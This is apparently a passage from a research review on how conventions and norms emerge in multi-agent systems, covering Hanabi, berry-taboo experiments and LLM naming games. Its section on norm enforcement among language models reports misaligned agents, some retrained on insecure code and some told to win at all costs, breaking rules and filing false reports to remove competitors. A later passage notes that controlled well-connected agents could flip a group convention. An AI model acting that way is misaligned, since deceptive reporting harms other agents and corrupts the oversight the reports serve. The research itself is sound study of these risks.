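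Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that agents in this setting develop shared meanings only if there are at least three of them and each can interact with every other. An example with three agents, A, B and C, and only two signals shows why. A and C both send to B, so they must use the signals in the same way. A also has to understand C, so it must respond to signals in the same way that it sends them. The same is true of B and C.

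A third agent doesn't help if it never meets one of the others. Suppose A and B play only with C. They can both send in one code and receive in another while C does the reverse, and every round will succeed. But when A sends to B, B will read the signal in the wrong code and always fail. The researchers got a similar result with four agents in two groups of two, where each agent played only with the other group. The agents' average reward fell to 0.68 when everyone could play together. Harder versions, with unequal rewards or with three states and three actions, supported the same two conditions.

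These pairs come close to convention capture if the designers want new agents to be able to join. Shared meanings would serve the designers better, and many runs showed that they were attainable. Neither agent could have switched to them alone without losing reward. If A changed how it responded to *c* and *d* while B kept sending as before, A would fail whenever B was the sender.

The learning rule probably made the old codes harder to change. Each agent added up all the rewards a signal had earned and had stopped trying random alternatives after 5,000 rounds. If the newcomer learned B's use of *c*, A lost 1 each time it sent *c* to the newcomer but gained 1 each time it sent *c* to B, so on average A's total for *c* did not change. Agents that forgot old rewards, or kept trying alternatives, might have recovered.

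### How much do players rely on a convention?

Testing with a third agent can show that two players don't share a code, but not how much of their success depends on one. A higher score is only a rough guide, because agents may earn it just by acting better. Showing that messages carry information isn't enough either. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents on simple games with a message channel and found messages that predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. They recommend changing a message and checking whether the receiver's behaviour changes.

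In Hanabi, researchers can calculate how often a player would fail by relying only on what hints literally mean. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compare this with how often players really fail:

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

Suppose a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and has a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. After the player counts the cards in view, eight possibilities remain. Two are blue 4s, and the others are one each of red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5. Only the red 2 and the two blue 4s would succeed, so the predicted failure rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made many plays like this and failed only 10% of the time, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates would be 52.5 percentage points.

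Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, used the measure to compare people with agents trained by off-belief learning. Level 1 agents learn to infer little from earlier moves beyond their literal content, and agents at higher levels can infer more.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 agents | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
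| Level 5 agents | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

Judged by literal content alone, the level 5 agents and the people took much bigger risks than the level 1 agents, yet they failed less often. The people played on a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the gap between their apparent risk and their failure rate is probably larger than it would be for casual players.

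Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the partner's choices reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what it has seen and heard in the game. In a simulation of over 2 million plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

A gap that stays away from zero shows that at least one condition fails, but it does not prove that the players share a convention. The gap would also be positive if one player tended to hint at playable cards and the other read nothing into the hints. A gap of zero does not rule out a convention either, because a player that only plays cards it knows are safe has a gap of zero whatever its partner's hints mean.

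Similar gaps can also come from different conventions. Three-quarters of the level 5 gap came from the habit of playing a card immediately after the partner hinted its colour. Based on the hints' literal content, 41.1% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 0.8% did. People had this habit too, but they also hinted about one card to tell a partner to play another. In one such situation, the predicted failure rate was 69.6% and the actual rate was 5.7%. Level 5 agents rarely made this kind of play.

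### What happens when a convention is blocked?

Fukushima and Puphal also tested what the level 5 agents lost when they could not use parts of their convention. Whenever an agent was about to make a play in a chosen situation, the researchers blocked it and the agent took its next-best action. As a control, they blocked plays at random just as often, because blocking any common play disrupts the game.

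The researchers first blocked plays made immediately after a colour hint, which were about 40% of all plays. The average score fell by 2.03 points from 24.10. Many of the blocked plays reappeared at the agent's next turn, so the hint kept its meaning and the agents mainly lost time. When the researchers stopped the agents from ever playing a card that only colour hints had pointed to, the score fell by 5.77 points.

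They then divided plays into narrower situations and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking them one at a time added up to 0.77. The largest drop from a single block was 0.39 points, and random blocking at the same rate accounted for 0.27 of that. When one situation was blocked, the agents could apparently convey much the same information through others. So if designers block one private signal and the score barely changes, they can't conclude that the agents did not rely on the signal, or that they have stopped using the information it conveyed.

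The exact performance losses apply only to these agents, because the researchers did not retrain them. Retrained agents might have found better substitutes and lost less.

A group can rely heavily on a convention without harm. Level 5 agents averaged 24.16 points together and people averaged 18.52, although people had the larger gap. Both benefited from inferring more from hints than their literal meaning. The gap does not measure what the designers want, so it cannot distinguish a useful convention from one that has captured the group.

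The harm depends partly on the partner. When a level 5 agent played with a level 1 agent, it still often treated a colour hint as an instruction to play the card, though its partner had not learned to use hints that way. After these hints, 13.3% of its plays failed, compared with about 1% when it played with a copy of itself. The mixed pair averaged 19.33 points, while level 1 agents playing together averaged 21.09.

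### Comparing the tests

Cross-play, the usual test with new partners, is informative only if the agents already play well. Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of their 22 versions of other-play because the agents played too badly even with their own partners. They also warn against using only a few runs. In one version, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest, which could have made the whole version look bad.

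Tests with people can reveal problems that cross-play misses, and a literal baseline can help explain them. Fukushima and colleagues analysed Hanabi games in which people played with one of three programs. Judged by the literal content of the hints, people's plays were similarly risky with all three, with predicted failure rates of 38% to 41%. The actual failure rates were 14.4% and 17.6% with the two programs that chose hints by reasoning about intentions, and 34.4% with the one that did not. Two people made more than half of the plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different programs.

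A speaker can also pass a test with people. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a model trained to be understood while keeping its messages short. As pictures recurred over a 20-trial game, its messages to a human listener became shorter and the listener became more accurate. Some of the improvement may have come from the listeners getting used to the pictures. The listeners, like GPT-5's human partners, also helped to form the convention from the start.

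None of these tests alone shows that compatibility keeps a convention in place. To test that, designers could change one agent's behaviour and see whether that agent loses reward, then change the whole group's behaviour and see whether the new convention lasts.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New partner | Behaviour that works only with a training partner | Conventions that all the runs share but people don't; whether a failure comes from clashing conventions or an unfamiliar situation |
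| Human listener | Messages that people understand less well than the agents do | Hidden meanings in messages that people can still use; why people fail |
| Literal baseline | Success that literal content cannot explain, and the situations where it occurs | Whether the convention serves the designers; conventions that players don't need because they take only safe actions |
| Added third agent | Pairs that use a signal one way when sending and another when receiving | Codes that all the agents share but people can't understand; agents that keep a separate code for each partner |
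| Noise in place of pictures | Codes that work even when the input shows nothing | Other codes whose meanings people would not recognise |

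## Can punishment keep a useless or harmful rule in place?

The private codes in Hanabi and the picture games lasted without enforcement, because partners would no longer understand an agent that dropped the code on its own. Groups can also maintain a rule by punishing anyone who breaks it, with anything from an honest teammate's warning to expulsion. Punishment can sustain rules that agents would otherwise have good reason to break, including rules that benefit nobody.

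### When does it pay to obey?

An agent that cares only about its own reward does better by following a rule if

*c* < *p* × *s*,

where *c* is what following the rule costs, *p* is the chance that the others punish a violation, and *s* is the size of the penalty.

Suppose a group of robots has a rule that each must turn in a full circle before entering a room, which wastes time worth 2 points. If the others punish half of all violations with a penalty of 10 points, a robot that breaks the rule loses 5 points on average, so each robot turns in a circle. If they punish only one violation in ten, a violator loses 1 point on average, so the robots do better by walking straight in. The rule holds if the chance of punishment is above 20%.

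The inequality does not depend on what the rule achieves, so a rule that prevented collisions would have the same threshold as a useless one if following it reduced an agent's payoff by the same amount. Punishment can also stabilize a good outcome that would not otherwise last. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lone defector earns 3 instead of 1, so an expected penalty of more than 2 would make mutual cooperation stable.

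Boyd and Richerson (1992) argued in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that punishment can sustain any behaviour, not only cooperation. Their examples included wearing a tie, being kind to animals and eating the brains of dead relatives.

Those who punish provide a public good, so members who follow the rule but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). If everyone leaves it to others, *p* falls and the rule collapses. Boyd and Richerson's solution was a strategy that also punishes those who fail to punish. The same inequality then applies to enforcement. If an agent loses 3 points by punishing a violator but has a 50% chance of losing 10 if it doesn't, punishing is the better choice.

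A rule enforced by punishment can be a case of convention capture. Each agent follows and enforces the rule because the others do, and would stop if the others did. But if someone outside the group pays agents to punish, those agents have a reason to punish whatever the others do, and the payment keeps the rule in place.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how a pointless rule affects agents that learn everything from scratch. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, gathered berries in 24 colours, earning 4 points per berry. One colour was poisonous and, 100 steps after an agent ate it, reduced the agent's reward to 1 point per berry. By then the agent had eaten so many other berries that it was hard for it to tell which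 one had caused the drop.

Agents could also fire a beam at one another. The shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one looked a different colour to the others, and whoever hit it with the beam gained a net 15 points instead of losing 20. In other populations, a second, harmless berry was also taboo, with the same consequences. A third set of populations had no taboos.

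An agent forgoes at most 4 points by passing up a forbidden berry and loses 35 if it is hit. By the inequality above, avoiding the berry gives a higher expected score once the chance of punishment exceeds about 11%, whether or not the berry is poisonous.

Populations without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. Those with a taboo on it did, and eventually earned more as a group, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Surprisingly, adding the pointless taboo helped further. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, populations with both taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth than those with only the poison taboo. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for the ten comparisons.

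Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. An agent has to learn separately which berries to avoid, but chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. Two taboos produce more violations early on, so agents learn to punish sooner, and reliable punishment then teaches them to avoid the poisonous berry. To check this, the researchers placed each trained agent in a room with only one object. Agents from populations with both taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

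Differences between populations support this explanation less clearly. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (correlation −0.79). Among the 15 with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance. These 15 populations all punished a lot early on, so they may have varied too little for a relationship to show.

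In an earlier version of the paper, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), each correct punishment loses the group 20 points and each punishment of an unmarked agent loses it 55. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing at random, while those that also had the pointless taboo did not. But the pointless taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. The researchers suggest that the reward lost by maintaining a useless rule may have cancelled out its later benefits, or that agents avoided poison partly by moving more slowly.

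So the experiment does not show a lasting loss to the designers' objective, and for a while the pointless rule helped. It also does not show that agents would keep such a rule by themselves, because the environment decided which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing. An agent gained 15 points by hitting a marked agent even if nobody else ever punished anyone. Designers could presumably have ended the useless taboo by removing the reward for enforcing it.

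### The case for silly rules, and the bill

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, had already proposed another benefit. They call a rule "silly" if following it has no direct effect on anyone else's welfare, however much it means to the people who follow it. Their example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Ethnographers found that Awá men carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of them. The men also keep their arrows warm in smoke, for no apparent practical reason. Others mocked one man who made his arrows too long and decorated them with bright feathers.

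In this model, silly rules let agents find out at little risk whether their group enforces its rules. Members don't know how many of the others are willing to punish violations, and each must decide whether to stay or leave. When an important rule is at stake, a potential victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. When a silly rule is at stake, the victim neither gains nor loses anything but still sees whether the bystander is a punisher.

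If agents lose nothing by showing that they are willing to punish, more silly rules are always better. The researchers proved that as silly rules make up nearly all of a group's interactions, its members lose almost nothing from being uncertain about enforcement. In simulations with 100 agents per group, groups with many silly rules that demanded little of their members were more likely to survive a false alarm about enforcement. They also broke up faster when there really were too few punishers to make membership worthwhile.

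The result reverses when punishers lose more per interaction. At a loss of 0.02, groups with the most silly rules collapsed rapidly, while those with the fewest kept their members. If 95% of interactions concern silly rules, there are 20 interactions for every important one, so a punisher loses 0.40 over that period. If 70% of members are punishers and an agent is the potential victim half the time, its average gain from each important interaction is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.20. Membership is therefore worth 0.18 to a punisher with no silly rules, but −0.20 with 95% silly rules, so the punisher should leave. At a loss of 0.0005 per interaction, the punisher would lose only 0.01 over the same 20 interactions.

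This is a real loss, but the group is not stuck with it, because members can leave. Agents that designers have assigned to a shared task may not be able to leave.

### When agents make their own rules

Both of these studies gave agents their rules in advance. In the berry-growing game of Köster and colleagues, agents formed their own rules, and a field that started yellow stayed yellow. In the standard version, 24 agents could grow berries of five colours. A different group of six agents preferred each of four colours, and no agent preferred the fifth.

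Any single-colour field therefore leaves most of the group working for a colour they like less. If everyone grows red, this is true of 18 of the 24 agents. Agents did this work when coordination required it, and sometimes switched from one convention to another. Settling on red isn't convention capture, because no other colour would serve the group better. If each agent eats one berry, a field of any of the four favourites yields 6 × 2 + 18 × 1 = 30 points, while a field of the fifth colour yields only 24.

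In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) adapted this game to test whether agents could develop norms by watching one another punish. Their version had red, green and blue berries. Half of the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half got twice as much from green, and none preferred blue. An agent took on the colour it had last planted, or turned grey after eating, so the others could see what it had been doing. Agents could zap one another. The first zap froze the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon after removed it for another 25 and deducted 10 points.

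Each agent had a classifier, a network that learned from every zap in the group to predict whether the others would punish what the agent was looking at. The agent then received an extra reward for punishing in line with that prediction:

- +α for zapping an agent if the classifier put the chance of punishment at 50% or more
- −β for zapping an agent if it put the chance below 50%
- 0 for not zapping

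In the main experiments, β was twice α.

This produces what Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. Suppose that early on, by chance, the classifiers estimate a 55% chance of punishment for agents that plant green and 45% for those that plant red. Zapping a green planter then earns a bonus, and zapping a red one incurs a penalty. The agents punish green more, the classifiers' estimate for green rises, and planting green stops being worthwhile, so the group can settle on red without any agent having chosen it.

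Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier filled more than half of the field with one colour on average, and earned more than groups of ordinary learners even after subtracting the penalties for being punished. They also earned more over ten runs of a second game, in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. They zapped about as often as ordinary learners in the first game and more often in the second, so they earned more by changing whom they zapped.

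However, some groups settled on blue, the colour that no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and punish those that planted nothing, their classifiers learned to approve of blue planting. A rough calculation shows what this cost them. It assumes that each colour ripens in proportion to its share of the field and that agents divide the berries equally, and it leaves out time spent planting and punishing. The figures are relative to a field of blue:

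| Field | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parts red, green and blue | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All red | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

A group that grows only blue earns more than twice as much as one that never coordinates, but a third less than it could by growing red. Switching to red would double the reward of half the agents and leave the rest no worse off. The loss is measured in the agents' own training reward, and other runs reached the better outcomes.

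It is less clear how much of this was due to punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the classifier made agents more likely to be punished for departing from the established colour, which would discourage anyone from trying red. But a lone red planter's berries would hardly ripen in a blue field anyway, so blue might have lasted without any punishment. Removing the extra reward for punishing in a blue group would help separate the two causes.

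The researchers also froze the classifiers partway through training, so agents could no longer revise their view of what the group disapproved of. This may have helped to preserve bad norms as well as good ones. In the pollution game, groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first, but their rewards soon fell, possibly because punishment had made the forbidden behaviour so rare that the classifiers had too few examples to keep classifying it as forbidden.

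### Norm enforcement among language models

Researchers have also begun to test language models with silly rules. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes a test with 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words. A community enforces the norms, but the model's instructions never mention them. These norms are unlikely to appear in the model's training data, so a model that follows one has probably learned it from the community.

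In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) examined whether language-model agents could enforce useful rules. Their agents competed to market products on social media, to win users for a chatbot, or to catch fish from a shared lake. The instructions included norms against behavior like deceptive claims and overfishing, and agents could report one another. In the simplest system, any report removed its target, which earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

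Half of the agents in each group were "bad". Some had received further training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings, and others had instructions to win at all costs. The retrained agents broke the norms more often than good ones. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed so many false reports against competitors that the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, they reported mostly real violations, probably because they would also lose out if others emptied the lake. When the bad agents in that setting had instructions to win aggressively instead, false reports eliminated most of the group within three rounds.

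False reports weaken the incentive to obey. If agents that follow a rule may also be punished, following it pays only if

*c* < (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *s*,

where *p*₁ is the chance of punishment for those who break the rule and *p*₀ is the chance for those who follow it. Take the robots again, with a cost of 2 and a penalty of 10. If the others punish half of the robots that break the rule and 40% of those that follow it, obeying saves only 1 point on average, and the rule no longer holds.

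Ye and Steinhardt tried four improvements. "Checked" has a small language model verify each report before removing anyone. "Backfire" also removes the reporter if the report turns out to be false. "RepVote" gives each agent a reputation of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the verifier accepted and *f* the number it rejected. The verifier examines an agent only once the reputations of those reporting it add up to at least 2/3, the starting reputation of a single agent. "EscRepVote" makes each false report count for more than the one before.

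An agent with four accepted and four rejected reports has a reputation of 6/11, or 0.55, under RepVote, so two such agents can trigger a check. Under EscRepVote, if the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, the same agent's reputation is 6/37, or 0.16, and it takes five such agents to trigger a check.

The researchers scored each system by how well it removed violators while sparing other agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. They tested 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent:

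| System | Marketing, retrained agents | Chatbot, retrained agents | Fishing, retrained agents | Lowest of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Backfire did best in several combinations where the bad agents had instructions to abuse the reporting system, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake.

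Removing rule-abiding agents clearly works against the designers' objective, but it is not convention capture. A false report helps the agent that files it by eliminating a competitor, whether or not other agents also file false reports. The norms were also useful, and the designers had written them. A more accurate system would enforce a useless or harmful norm as effectively as a useful one, because the verifier checks agents only against the norms it has been given.

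## Do groups of language models settle on choices that a single model would not favour?

Agents in a naming game start with no shared rule, unlike Ye and Steinhardt's agents, which got their norms from the people who built the system. Researchers watch which rule the agents settle on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran this game with groups of language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. The groups reliably agreed on a name, and they favoured some names over others even when a model asked on its own had no detectable preference.

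### How the game works

In the main version, 24 copies of one model play with a list of ten letters, which serve as the names. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Before choosing, an agent sees a record of its own last five games, including both players' choices and the points. Its instructions describe a two-player game and never mention a group. Agents can't see which letter is popular overall, and they earn nothing for group-wide agreement. The program also shuffles the list for every agent in every game, because language models often favour options by their position.

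At first the agents can only guess. Two random choices match one time in ten, so each agent loses 35 points per game on average. Once everyone uses the same letter, each agent gains 100 points per game, and an agent that switched letters on its own would lose 50.

Ashery and colleagues tested groups made up of copies of a single model, using Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The groups reached agreement with every model, and with all but Llama 2, the oldest, they did so within 15 rounds of play by the whole group. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

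### A preference that no member started with

Some letters won far more often than others, although each should win about equally often if they were equivalent in every way. The favourites differed between models. Individual preferences explained some of these results. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly picked A, and groups always settled on A. The ten-letter list left A out, and on that list Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference in their first choices, but their groups still favoured particular letters. This is collective bias, a group's tendency to settle on one of several equivalent options beyond what its members' initial preferences explain.

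To find the source of the bias, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Agents chose M 48.7% of the time after one game and 56.3% of the time on their third choice.

The agents had no preference between the letters at the start, but they reacted differently to the same experience depending on which letter was which. The table pairs each likely history with its mirror image, in which Q and M swap places:

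| First two games | Chance of choosing M next | Chance of choosing Q after the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Chose M, partner chose Q; then chose Q, partner chose M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Chose Q, partner chose M; then both chose M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Both chose Q; then chose Q, partner chose M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Both chose M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An unbiased agent would have the same figure in both columns. The figure for M is higher in every row, and most of the difference comes from agents that have failed twice. As M becomes more common, more of the agents' successful games involve it, which gives them further reason to choose it. A tester who asked the model for a single letter, with no history, would not detect this bias.

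### Bias amplified, created and reversed

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced the letters with eleven pairs of socially meaningful words, such as "man" and "woman". They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) and Microsoft's Phi-4.

An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five games can have only 1,365 different histories, including the shorter ones from the start of play. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each history, then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities. This made it practical to run each game 1,000 times and to study very large groups. The simulations agreed closely with groups of live models in the three cases where the researchers compared them.

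In groups of 24, interaction changed the members' preferences in three ways. GPT-4o and Llama provide an example of each:

- With "American" and "Mexican", single agents leaned towards "Mexican", and groups settled on it more often than that lean would suggest. The group amplified a bias.
- With "White" and "African", single agents were neutral, but groups favoured "African". The group created a bias.
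- With "straight" and "gay", single agents leaned towards "straight", but groups favoured "gay". The group reversed a bias.

The direction of a group's bias was hard to predict from single agents. When choosing between "her" and "his", agents of all four models started with nearly identical preferences, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his". The bias also varied in strength, with Llama groups settling on the same word almost every time for each pair and GPT-4o groups of this size showing only a mild bias.

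### Why larger groups become predictable

GPT-4o's mild bias grew with the size of the group. For "White" and "African", Flint and colleagues report that the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and finally 1.00 across four increasing group sizes.

A simplified game shows how this can happen. Suppose that in each round every agent hears one word, A or B, from each of two random members of the group, and forgets what it heard in earlier rounds. If the words match, the agent repeats that word. If they differ, it chooses A 60% of the time. An agent that has heard nothing yet chooses A or B with equal probability, so testing it alone would reveal no bias.

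If a share *a* of a very large group says A in one round, the share in the next is

*a*² + 2*a*(1 − *a*) × 0.6.

The share rises from 50% to 55%, then 60%, then 65%, and passes 90% in the eleventh round. A always wins. In a group of ten, though, chance typically moves the share by about 16 percentage points in a round. The agents' lean towards A adds only 5 points, so B can easily get ahead and stay there. In a group of 10,000, chance moves the share by only about half a point.

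Flint and colleagues' equation does the same job for real models' reactions and five-game memories. It describes an infinitely large group, in which luck averages out:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents whose memory holds history *k*, and d*x*ₖ/d*t* is how fast that share changes. *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with history *i* has history *k* after playing an agent with history *j*. Such a meeting occurs with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, so the double sum adds up all the ways agents can arrive at history *k*. The term −*x*ₖ accounts for agents leaving history *k*, since each new game rewrites part of an agent's memory. The group stops changing when arrivals and departures balance for every history, which happens when all the agents remember only one word.

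Whether such an agreement would survive a small disturbance depends on the model. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the equation implies that agreement on either word is stable. A very large group that already said "White" would go on saying it, but a group starting from scratch never reaches that agreement. For Llama and the same pair, agreement on "White" is unstable, so a few departures from it would grow. In both cases the outcome depends on how agents react before they first agree. The error-driven selection described earlier instead moves a group between conventions over a very long time.

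The size at which a group becomes fully predictable varies widely. Two Llama agents are enough for "short" and "tall", whereas Qwen groups need around 10,000 agents for "Black" and "White". Size can also change the kind of bias. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more, so a test with five agents would miss it. A predictable group may still not reach full agreement, as large Llama groups never did on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more".

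### Agreement by luck

Groups can reach agreement even when agents earn no points for matching. In the experiments in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026), one agent names an object and another adds the word to its memory. A speaker equally inclined to say "dog" or "cat" still has to say one of them. The listener treats that arbitrary choice as evidence and repeats it to others, so a chance lead can grow into agreement. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with the random drift of genes in a population.

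Groups of eight GPT-4o agents sometimes ended on "dog" and sometimes on "cat", whereas groups of 800 consistently ended on "cat". In Tanaka's model, the chance that a slightly favoured word wins is roughly

1 / (1 + exp(−*mNh*/α)),

where *N* is the size of the group, *m* is the number of words in each message, *h* is the strength of the speakers' bias, and α is how far a listener's inclinations move towards each message. Take one-word messages, α = 0.2 and *h* = 0.01, a bias so small that an evenly balanced speaker says the favoured word 50.25% of the time. The formula gives that word a 60% chance of winning in a group of eight, 99.3% in a group of 100, and near certainty in a group of 800. Detecting so slight a bias in a single agent would take well over 100,000 trials.

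Tanaka concludes that agreement among language models is not in itself evidence that they reasoned their way to an answer. It isn't evidence of convention capture either, because these agents get no reward for matching, so an agent would lose nothing by dropping the group's word.

### Memory, networks and mixed groups

In these experiments any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents three fixed neighbours, and varied how many past games the agents could see. Half of their networks had short paths between agents. The other half were more centralised or had tighter local clusters, with longer paths between them. The table shows how often two agents matched at the end of a run:

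| Games remembered | Short paths | Longer paths and tighter clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

A longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network, probably because agents kept acting on outdated games. The clustered networks also kept more letters than the others. With a ten-game memory, the clustered networks settled about three times as fast as the others, after 190 games rather than 615, but different parts of the network settled on different conventions. Neighbours mostly matched, so a designer who looked only at the success rate could easily overlook the split.

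Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. One picks whatever partners have chosen most often in the agent's memory, and the other repeats whatever has earned the agent most. The first rule fitted better, and it is a best reply to the recent past, much like the behaviour Young assumed for his players in 1993.

In much larger networks, the pattern of contacts occasionally changed which word won. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed between 1,000 and 100,000 of Flint and colleagues' simulated agents on four kinds of network. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run on every network reached agreement, and in 40 of these combinations the same word won most runs on all four networks. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, "she" beat "he"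 in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all of them with 100,000.

More randomness in the models' answers can slow agreement or speed it up. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used a version of the naming game in which a listener only answers yes or no to a proposed word. Raising the models' temperature, the setting that controls randomness, slowed agreement in groups of a small Llama model and sped it up in groups of Phi-3. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 agents rejected so many proposals that each accumulated more than 30 words, and a group of 150 had still not agreed after 175,000 exchanges.

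*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) studies naming games between different models, drawn from seven families, and reports that the stronger model's convention takes over. It attributes this to language models' tendency to repeat the majority view in their memory, which is stronger in larger models. A mixed group may therefore end up with the bias of its most capable members.

### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

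Once a group agrees, it normally keeps its convention indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly groups hold to a convention by adding committed agents, which always gave the other name. Below a certain number, these agents only caused failed games, but above it everyone else switched to their name.

In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group. Among language models it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents) to 67% for Llama 2, where the committed agents were a majority. It also took fewer committed agents to dislodge a name that groups rarely chose for themselves than one they favoured. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favoured name without any committed agents.

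Both names earn the same points, so they should be equally hard to overturn if the reward for matching is all that sustains a convention. Passaro and colleagues' simulations give a rough measure of the asymmetry. In Qwen groups where everyone could meet, the median threshold across word pairs was 23% for overturning the less favoured word and 43.5% for the favoured one. So the agents kept using a word partly because their partners used it and partly because the model itself responded unevenly to the two words.

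The position of the committed agents also matters. In networks where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, Passaro and colleagues found a median threshold of 3% when the committed agents were the best connected, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they were the least connected. An attacker who controlled a few well-connected agents could therefore change a convention that looked secure in a test that paired agents at random.

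### Do the models simply remember the game?

The naming game is decades old, and descriptions of it are probably in language models' training data. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that Ashery and colleagues' agents may have been reproducing published results. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and answered that a successful choice should be repeated. A smaller number, though still many, predicted that the game would end in agreement.

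Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's program cuts an agent's list of names to the last one that matched. A name that has succeeded once will then succeed more often, with little contribution from the language model.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues defend the rule that prunes names after a match as a standard part of the naming game. They argue that it treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why some are favoured. Later studies by Flint and colleagues and by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert answer the objection more directly. Their agents drop the oldest game when their memory is full, and neither study describes a rule that prunes names after a match, but their groups still moved towards shared conventions.

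The reply to the main objection is that the models had misread their situation. When Ashery and colleagues asked whether the opponent was one player or a whole population, every model answered one player every time. Keeping the first successful name is the best plan for two players, but in a group different pairs succeed with different names, and the group would never agree if every pair kept its own. Recall also does not explain why one arbitrary letter would beat another, or why the favourite would differ between models.

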